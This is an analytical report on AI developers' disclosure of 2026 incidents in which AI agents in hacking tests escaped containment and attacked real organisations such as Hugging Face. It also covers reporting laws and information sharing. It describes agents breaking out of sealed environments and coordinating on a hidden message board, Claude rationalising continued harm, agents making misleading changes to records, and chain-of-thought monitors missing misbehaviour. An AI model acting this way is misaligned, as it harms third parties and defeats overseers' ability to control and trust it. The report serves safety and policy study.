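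A business that lets agents work on its own systems would surely want to know that similar agents had evaded their restrictions elsewhere. But no published message shows OpenAI's managers worrying about losing such customers, and no published sales figures show that the company lost any.

The fear of being singled out is easier to document. In its response to California, OpenAI complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The first developer to disclose is the only one with a visible problem, while competitors with similar incidents look safe. If all of them disclosed at once, each would attract less blame. OpenAI's complaint shows that it resents being treated as the exception, but the complaint came months after the wiki became public and may have been only about the court case.

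Windows Central reports that people close to OpenAI told *WIRED* the company had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and now favoured positive findings. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, wrote to OpenAI about allegations that it had made it harder for employees to warn regulators and the public. Neither source concerns accidents with agents, and both rely on what other people said, so they make a reputational motive for withholding safety findings only a little more plausible.

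OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public, and confirmed the wiki incident a day after Reuters reported it. In both cases, outsiders already knew that something had happened, so OpenAI had less to gain from staying silent.

In May, by contrast, OpenAI volunteered that it had mistakenly exposed some models' chain of thought during training. A post titled *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* notes that the company also reported no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor. OpenAI doesn't hide all bad news, but it seems readier to volunteer a problem when it can also say that the consequences were small. The Astra finding is an exception, because OpenAI published it without any such reassurance.

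### How liability rewards and punishes silence

In a negligence case, a company is usually liable only for harm it should have foreseen, and an earlier incident can show that it had been warned. If a company discloses a near miss, plaintiffs may therefore quote the announcement when they sue over a later accident.

OpenAI's July announcement had a similar effect within two weeks. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote that OpenAI had been "on notice" of the risks, quoting the company's description of its tests. They ordered it to preserve all records of earlier intrusions, internal investigations and staff complaints. They also told it to stop running hacking evaluations of that kind until it could show that it could run them responsibly. A developer reading this letter might conclude that disclosure invites legal demands.

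The letter also shows that silence gives a developer limited protection. To argue that OpenAI had been warned, the attorneys general relied on Reuters reports that an agent had left notes on escaping the company's restrictions and that earlier tests had run with monitoring disconnected. OpenAI had announced neither, but employees or other sources had talked, and the states could use their accounts just as well as an official statement.

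Concealment can be grounds for a separate legal claim. California argues both that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying it tested its models under strict control. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's lawsuit of 1 June over harm from ChatGPT also combines negligence claims with claims of deceptive practices and misrepresentation. A state can use the same internal records to argue that a company knew of a danger and that its reassurances were false.

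Suppose a company loses R by admitting an incident now, through bad publicity and legal trouble. If it later has a serious accident, which happens with probability p, proof that it knew of the earlier incident adds F to the damages. The company's expected loss from disclosing is therefore R + pF.

If it keeps quiet, the incident may still come out, with probability x. The company then loses R after all, plus a penalty D for deceiving people. After an accident, there is also a probability y that the victims' lawyers obtain internal records that prove what it knew. Silence therefore costs x(R + D) + pyF on average, and disclosure is cheaper if

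xD > (1 − x)R + p(1 − y)F

Suppose R is $20 million, F is $100 million, p is 0.1 and y is 0.8. If the incident has a 25% chance of coming out, the company is better off disclosing it only if the penalty for deception is above $68 million. At a 50% chance, a penalty above $24 million is enough.

The fear of foreseeability is a weaker reason for silence than it first appears. In this example, it accounts for only $2 million of the gain from silence, because the lawyers will probably get the records anyway. If they were certain to get them, it would add nothing. Most of the gain comes from avoiding R for as long as the secret lasts. However, the calculation assumes that the company investigated the incident and kept records, which the fear of litigation may discourage.

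The penalties California is seeking look small by this standard. Smalley puts them at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so one defendant would need 9,600 violations to owe $24 million. A court might reach that number if it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, but is unlikely to if it counted only the incidents. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money that people lost and to change its practices, which could cost far more than the fines.

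A deception claim is also easier to bring against a company that has made specific promises. A company can avoid such claims by disclosing what goes wrong, but it can also avoid them by promising less. If developers respond to California's lawsuit by making vaguer statements about how they supervise their tests, rivals will learn less.

### Which motive fits best

The record best supports concern for reputation as OpenAI's reason for leaving out the wiki, though not conclusively. The strongest evidence is the technical report of 26 August, in which OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Axios reported. A company chiefly worried about lawsuits would have hesitated to publish that admission, since it helps anyone arguing that the attack was foreseeable. Having already admitted to warning signs from late May, OpenAI had less to lose legally by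 disclosing the wiki too. But that disclosure would have shown that the trouble went beyond one hacking test, and would have given the press a new story.

Fear of liability remains a serious possible motive. Three weeks before the report came out, the attorneys general had demanded records of earlier intrusions, which gave OpenAI's lawyers good reason to be careful about any other incident. The alleged refusal to give California details would fit a legal motive better than a reputational one, because the state could have received them without the public seeing them immediately. Internal messages that emerge in the lawsuit may show whose advice the company followed.

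None of this explains very well why OpenAI gave no warning in June. The Hugging Face attack had not yet happened, no attorney general was asking about escaped agents, and OpenAI may simply have regarded the wiki as a curiosity for researchers. OpenAI's own explanation is most convincing for those weeks, though that is also when a warning would have reached rivals soonest.

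## Whether rivals repeated the same hazards in 2026, and what disclosure changed

A warning from OpenAI in June 2026 might have helped others, because at least one competitor was running the same kind of test. Between January and late July, OpenAI and Anthropic models acted against real organisations during hacking tests in three separate places. Both companies also accidentally exposed models' chain of thought to the system that assigns rewards in training, although researchers had publicly advised against this in 2025.

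### Hacking tests that reached real targets

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran some on its own systems. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises, ran others with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models, ran a third set.

Reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI give this order of events.

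| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | A Claude model breaks into real systems during a test, and nobody notices |
| April | Claude models start a further series of break-ins, and nobody notices |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a hidden message board and reaching the internet |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
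| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and OpenAI connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its records and stops its hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 25–28 July | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI act against real targets during AISI's test |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the organisations affected |
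| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about a similar incident with OpenAI's models |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | AISI and OpenAI publish accounts of the outside tests |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports on the Hugging Face attack |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January break-in |

Anthropic's break-ins happened first but were among the last to become known. In July, the company said the earliest was in April. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found a set of tests that its first search had missed, including one that contained an incident from January. Anthropic now counts four incidents in seven test runs.

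The incidents did real damage. In the most serious one, Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, Claude put harmful software online, and it ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour.

### How the causes differed

OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed environment, while at Irregular a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. But according to OpenAI (2026), AISI did not explicitly tell the models how they could and could not use that access.

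| Test | Internet access | How models reached real systems | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | Blocked | Unknown software flaws | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Open by mistake | Open connection | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Open by mistake | Open connection | Irregular |
| AISI's | Open on purpose | Permitted connection | AISI |

Only the two cases at Irregular involve the same technical fault, and they are very similar. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the made-up company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website, so Claude attacked the real site. OpenAI describes the same coincidence in a test of its own model, and the two companies may have used the same exercise. Neither company could have warned the other, because neither they nor Irregular knew that the internet connection was open.

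The incidents look more alike if classified by what the models were doing when they went astray, because most of the models were stuck. The exercise that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 22% of the exercise but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. METR adds that some tasks were unintentionally impossible. In two of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, Claude likewise could not reach its simulated target and looked elsewhere.

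Developers can act on that finding in any test environment by checking beforehand that every task has a solution. Anthropic asks outside testers to do this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It published that advice on 31 August, five days after OpenAI released its figures, but may have reached the same conclusion from its own incidents.

Both companies had also protected their tests less well than their other work. OpenAI was already monitoring the chain of thought in much of its training and internal use, but not in the tests that went wrong. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic had spent the spring tightening security across the company and later admitted that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Either company could have warned the other to monitor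 its tests as closely as its products if it had noticed its own lapse in time.

### What OpenAI's announcement set off

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July gave few details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the attack at a press event two days later. On 25 July Hugging Face's CEO, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that he asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study.

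Anthropic knew only that a rival's models had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test, but that was enough for it to check whether its own had done so. Within a day it had found three incidents spanning six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500.

Such rare events are easy to miss. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. A random 1% sample of those 141,006 runs would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.99⁶), and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything either.

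Anthropic then notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website. OpenAI doesn't explain what led Irregular to look, but the timing suggests it was Anthropic's notice. If so, OpenAI's announcement led, through Anthropic and the two companies' shared supplier, Irregular, to the discovery of another accident involving OpenAI's own models.

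A shared supplier can expose several developers to the same hazard, but it can also warn them about it. Irregular needed only to close one faulty environment to protect both of its customers, whereas it would have learned nothing about its own systems from a flaw in OpenAI's.

METR (2026) also searched its own evaluations, and reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records of tests, training and other activity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further case as serious as the first four.

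Anthropic has also started to report milder cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around limits on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Rivals can still learn from the report which kinds of behaviour to look for.

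It is less clear whether a rival's warning alone will make a developer stop. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search, but Anthropic halted its tests only after it found signs that its own models might have reached the internet. Both companies later paused some training, OpenAI at what it called significant cost. These pauses show that developers in a race will accept delay after an accident of their own, but not that they would accept the same delay because of an accident elsewhere.

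OpenAI's fuller account helped a competitor's research. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat, or had already cheated, to get a high score. It then tested the model in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack, and thanked OpenAI for sharing the details. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved much better. This suggests that cheating in training contributes to such accidents, which is useful to any developer that trains models this way. Anthropic cautions that cheating isn't the only cause.

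Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A developer could therefore act on a warning and still have a similar incident.

### A test that went ahead after the warning

AISI began its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave models open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks.

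In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. One of OpenAI's agents used an access key that an Anthropic agent had left in public view. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, describes the attempts against real people and organisations as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm.

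OpenAI's announcement showed that models might attack a real company to do well in an exercise, and an open connection makes that easier. AISI still had some reason to think that the warning did not apply to it, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed environment and AISI's was open on purpose. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

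Anthropic had a finding closer to AISI's situation. By 24 July it knew that Mythos 5, mistakenly given internet access, had got into a real company's systems. AISI started its test, which included Mythos 5, the next day. Anthropic had stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July, but the halt evidently did not extend to AISI's. Anthropic's 30 July report mentions notifying Irregular and the affected organisations, but not AISI. Anthropic may have warned AISI privately, or may not have known that a test was about to begin.

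Taking a few days to check the facts would not normally count as concealment, but a warning is useful only if it arrives before the next trial, which in this case began within a day. AISI would probably have acted on a warning. When its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, it contained the activity within about an hour. It also no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. As soon as it suspects a problem, a developer could ask everyone testing its models to pause, and explain the cause later.

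### When the first explanation is wrong

Anthropic published its report on 30 July, only a week after its search began, and got part of the explanation wrong. The report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had written that it thought its targets were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude tended to interpret the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

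Researchers reached this conclusion partly by restarting the models from points in the original records and changing the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

The July report had also described it as somewhat reassuring that the most recent of the three models stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. When researchers reran that incident, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models misbehaved about 30% of the time. The newer models seem safer, but Anthropic doesn't know how well a simulation predicts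 what they would do on the real internet.

Anthropic said at the time that its July report was preliminary, and publishing early did help others start looking. But a rival that acted on that report and never read the correction might have checked only its network connections and not its models.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research also spent six days at OpenAI reviewing its account of the Hugging Face attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

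OpenAI reported that the agents' attempts to look up solutions were a main cause of the attack, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to know how the exercise would be scored. Many had already worked out the answers but believed that a second check would reject them. OpenAI did not run that check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. Removing impossible tasks would do more to prevent a similar accident than hiding the answers better, which would achieve little.

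METR also found that agents had made small misleading changes to about 7% of the records it examined. Anthropic found a related problem when it tested a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. Anthropic published this result, which OpenAI needs to know about because it is relying more heavily on this kind of monitoring after its own accident.

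### Training that exposed models' written reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for good attempts. A second model, the grader, often scores the attempts. Developers try to hide the first model's chain of thought from the grader so that the first model doesn't learn to leave bad intentions out of its chain of thought.

*OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* recounts that OpenAI published a paper warning against training on the chain of thought around the time it released its o3 model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic then did so by accident. Redwood Research reports that the chain of thought was exposed in 8% of training episodes for three Anthropic models (Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6). For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts, though it is unclear whether that figure covers all of the model's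 reinforcement learning or only one part. Anthropic had already reported similar errors when OpenAI disclosed its own in May 2026.

Two companies therefore made the mistake despite a public warning, even though both knew of the danger and one had written the warning. Anthropic traced its error to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training. By spring 2026 it was creating training environments faster than its systems could check them, and staff sometimes dismissed alarms about faulty ones as false. In April it froze changes for about a month to rebuild the software. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of its environments for various problems.

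This is strong evidence that haste and weak controls can cause a repeat even without secrecy. It is weaker evidence about whether a better warning would have worked. The 2025 paper told developers what to avoid, but they also needed to know that they could do it without noticing, and how to check. Redwood Research doesn't say what prompted OpenAI to build the detector that found its own error. If it was Anthropic's admission, Anthropic's disclosure led OpenAI to find a hidden mistake, just as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic in July.

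OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft of its report and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions. OpenAI reported that seeing the chain of thought had not measurably changed the grader's scores, and that a measure of how well the models' reasoning reveals misbehaviour had stayed fairly constant. The reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake had raised.

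OpenAI's measurements could still miss changes in rare behavior. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal, and neither measurement would reveal the change. How likely that is depends on how much training OpenAI did, a figure it left out of its published findings because it is commercially sensitive. A rival that had made the same mistake would want that figure to judge whether OpenAI's reassurance applied to its own models.

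### Whether a withheld finding led to a rival's accident

No incident that OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI has published shows a developer knowingly withholding a finding that would have prevented a rival's later accident.

What OpenAI's staff saw in late May is the closest case to a withheld finding that could have helped a rival. If OpenAI had told other developers then that agents were reaching the internet from sealed tests, Anthropic would probably have searched its records, as it did in July. It could have found the open connection about eight weeks sooner and prevented any break-ins in June or July, but those of January and April had already happened. OpenAI's leaders also had not yet understood what their staff had seen, so the company arguably had no finding to share.

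OpenAI probably knew about the wiki incident in June, but no rival is known to have had an accident because OpenAI stayed silent. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* points to a possible earlier case. OpenAI never explained the strange, garbled phrases in its o3 model's chain of thought, and the post suggests that pressure in training may have produced them. If OpenAI had established this and kept it quiet, it would have withheld a finding about the same hazard that later affected Anthropic. The post gives grounds for suspicion but no evidence of what OpenAI knew.

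The table sets each case against the four conditions that must all hold before secrecy can explain a repeat.

| Earlier finding and later accident | Developer had the finding | Withheld it until the trial | Other party did not already know | Other party would have acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's signs in late May; Anthropic's break-ins | Partly: staff saw the signs, leaders did not understand them | Yes, until 21 July | Yes | Probably, but too late for the earliest break-ins |
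| Anthropic's break-ins; OpenAI's at Irregular | Not until 24 July | No | Yes | Probably |
| Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5; AISI's test | Yes, from 24 July | Unclear; public on 30 July | Probably | Probably |
| OpenAI's announcement; AISI's test | Yes | No | No | No |
| The 2025 warning about grading reasoning; errors at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | No | No | No: both already tried to avoid it |

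The case in the third row comes closest to meeting all the conditions, but the delay lasted only days, and the other party was a government tester, not a competitor.

The table can include only accidents that somebody noticed and made public, so it probably understates the role of secrecy. To recognise a repeat that secrecy caused, outsiders must learn both that the rival had an accident and that the first developer privately knew of the hazard. When a rival ignores a published warning, outsiders need to learn only about the accident.

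Suppose each of these facts independently has a 30% chance of becoming public. Outsiders would recognise 30% of the repeats that followed a published warning, but only 9% of those that secrecy caused. If secrecy had caused ten repeats in 2026, there would still be a 39% chance (0.91¹⁰) that outsiders had recognised none of them. The lack of a proven case is therefore only weak evidence that secrecy caused no repeats.

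The cases also come mostly from the two developers that have published the most about their accidents. Companies that never search their records, or that search them and keep the results private, add no cases to the table.

Outside investigators can't easily uncover what developers withhold if they depend on an invitation. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover the earlier incidents in training, any wider pattern of similar behaviour, or how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation. METR therefore could not establish when OpenAI first knew of the danger. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it was aware while drafting that its work might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

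Anthropic has agreed to a broader inquiry into its own break-ins. METR has an initial eight weeks, can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and can talk to employees who have permission to share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that in October the company also gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its own staff, for safety reviews. The investigators could find out when someone at Anthropic first understood a hazard and whom they told. Similar information about OpenAI may be more likely to come from California's lawsuit, since a court can order the company to hand over its records.

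## Which findings the reporting laws and sharing agreements pass on

A warning helps a rival only if it arrives before the rival runs its own trial. In July 2026 there was only one day for such a warning, because Anthropic had identified its break-ins by the 24th and AISI began its hacking test on the 25th. The law requires developers to report some incidents, almost always to a government. Developers also share findings through voluntary arrangements, a few of which pass them directly to competitors.

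### What the laws require

Three American states regulate frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that New York's governor signed the final form of the RAISE Act on 27 March. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) records that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois closely followed the other two states' definitions and thresholds, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, so one description covers all three laws.

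A developer must report a "critical safety incident". According to the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured.
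4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers must report an incident before anyone is harmed only if the model deceived them.

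The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that this duty is separate from the one for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's draft guidance on incident reports covers only high-risk systems. The details for general-purpose models are in a code of practice, whose safety chapter appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Providers may follow the code or show another way that they comply.

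The table compares the four regimes. For New York it uses the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and for Illinois it uses the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, before it was signed into law.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident, such as a death, a serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm to property |
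| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Same | Same | Act's confidentiality rules |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
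| Accidents in internal tests | Only if they meet a trigger | Same | Same | If serious |
| Near misses | Only dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same | Only as background to a serious incident |
| Failed safety techniques | No separate duty | Same | Same | Only as a cause of a serious incident |
| What other developers see of the reports | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Same, from 2028 | Same, by 2029 | No provision for sharing them |

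All three states also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every company that trains a frontier model has to report, but the fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The American fines are small for companies of that size. A $1 million fine would rarely change the decision to report for the company in the earlier example, which would lose $20 million by admitting an incident.

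In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins when a developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. At OpenAI, a team saw warning signs in May that the company's leaders did not understand until July. In such a case, the wording would make it hard for a developer to argue that it had nothing to report until its leaders understood the signs.

A California report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was being used internally. A report under the European code covers much more, including the chain of events, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause. Another developer would find that analysis the most useful part, but the first report doesn't have to include it. The final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident.

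### Why the incidents of 2026 fell below the American thresholds

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI had lost control of its agents and they had carried out a cyberattack, but this fell short of the threshold because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

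The remaining ground for reporting is deception. METR found that agents had made small misleading changes to some of the records it examined. The test was designed to measure hacking, so one could argue that the agents deceived their developer and that the exception for tests designed to provoke deception does not apply. But the state would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the law does not define. The developer judges this first, and it has little reason to decide against itself when the answer is unclear.

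The other incidents are further from the threshold. Claude's break-ins injured nobody, and the agents on the German wiki mostly cheated on search tasks. The accidental exposure of models' chain of thought during training was a failed precaution with no victim. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI, and that none of these breakouts triggered the law.

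Europe's reporting threshold is lower. The code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and covers a model's entire life cycle, so it probably applied to the Hugging Face attack even though the models were in testing. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack by 20 July and would have had until 25 July to report it. But the Commission could not yet enforce the rules. Its powers to demand information or recall a model were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

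After the wiki incident, OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, although, as The Next Web pointed out, it had signed the European code. OpenAI has a point about near misses, which the code defines as serious incidents that could have happened but didn't. The code asks for data on them only when they seem connected to a serious incident. The wiki posts would have belonged in a European report only if OpenAI had connected them to the Hugging Face attack, and it maintained that the two were unrelated.

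Even a broader trigger would not have helped AISI. If the reporting period had started on 24 July, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on the 27th and a five-day deadline on the 29th, when AISI's test had already begun. A government office would then have needed time to read the report, work out who else was at risk and warn them.

### What competitors can read

The American laws make some safety findings public. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. These rules bring AI a little closer to Grossman's market for boxed apples, where buyers know that the seller has counted the apples and may not lie about the number.

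This makes bad evaluation results the kind of finding that the law is most likely to pass on to rivals, but the duty has large gaps. It covers only catastrophic risks, so a developer can leave out a test showing that a model cheats or misreports its work. The developer may also redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

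A more serious gap concerns models that a developer never releases. If a company abandons a model because tests show that the company can't control it, there is no public report, although a competitor about to train a similar model would find that result more useful than another account of a successful launch. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as a release.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

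Competitors will eventually see some information from the incident reports too. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical incidents. If incidents occur evenly through the year, the average wait for the next report is six months. A rival that runs a certain kind of test every month would run it about six more times in that period. Illinois's first report is not due until January 2029, two years after its law takes effect.

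Anonymity also limits what developers can learn from a yearly report. There are so few frontier developers that describing a faulty server or an unusual test may identify the company. The state will therefore be under pressure to leave out the details that other developers would need to find the same fault.

From 2028, Illinois also requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and any material departures from its published safety policy, which must cover how the company identifies and responds to critical incidents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. A competitor could learn from these that another company's monitoring had failed, but it might learn this a year late, and the findings would cover compliance more than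 technical causes.

State officials can forward individual incident reports, but mainly to other parts of government. In California, the possible recipients are the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but not developers.

### Attempts to widen the duty

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, first proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour, or a critical failure of controls, had demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster, even if nobody had been hurt. The attack fits that description better, though OpenAI might still have disputed that a break-in at one company made a disaster more likely.

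OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major developer to ask for a stronger version. According to Constantin, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

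That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and Claude's entry into a live database. It would probably also cover some near misses, because it includes conduct that *could* do such harm. But it would leave out the training errors and the wiki, where agents posted on pages that anyone could edit. OpenAI made its proposal on 21 August. By then, its leaders may have known about the wiki and realised that the definition excluded it.

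No federal law specifically governs what frontier developers must disclose. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill in Congress that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. A separate Senate proposal would impose a duty of care and let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies were taking precautions. Both were still proposals in mid-September. The reporting bill comes closer to covering near misses, because the attempts it would require companies to report could include failed ones.

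Older federal and state rules happen to cover some AI incidents. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. These rules protect shareholders and people whose data has leaked. A company the size of Google could have an alarming near miss in a test without affecting either group.

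A federal reporting law could also simplify the system. All three states can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule, so one national office could end up receiving the reports. Illinois can do so only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and consequential, and they say that how to sort incident information is one of the choices the state has to make early. One of the writers has since joined the California office that receives the reports. If the state followed their recommendation, the government would know more about incidents, but it would still need a way to warn other developers.

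*Trust but Verify* mainly covers serious incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm but did not. Its listed uses for such reports include preventing repeats, discovering new risks and checking whether safety measures work. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a broader duty could overwhelm officials with trivial cases. OpenAI's 80 alleged losses of control suggest that reports of that kind of event would be manageable. If five developers each reported 80 a year, officials would receive about eight reports a week. A duty to report every suspicious action would be much harder to manage, since Anthropic's search of its records picked out millions for closer review.

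### Employees who want to report

An employee may know about a finding that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose a danger, or to make them sign contracts that prevent such disclosures. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each employee who reports a danger through it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

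This protection covers few people and few findings. An employee qualifies only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who maintains training software might be the first to notice that the grader can see a model's chain of thought, but still not be protected.

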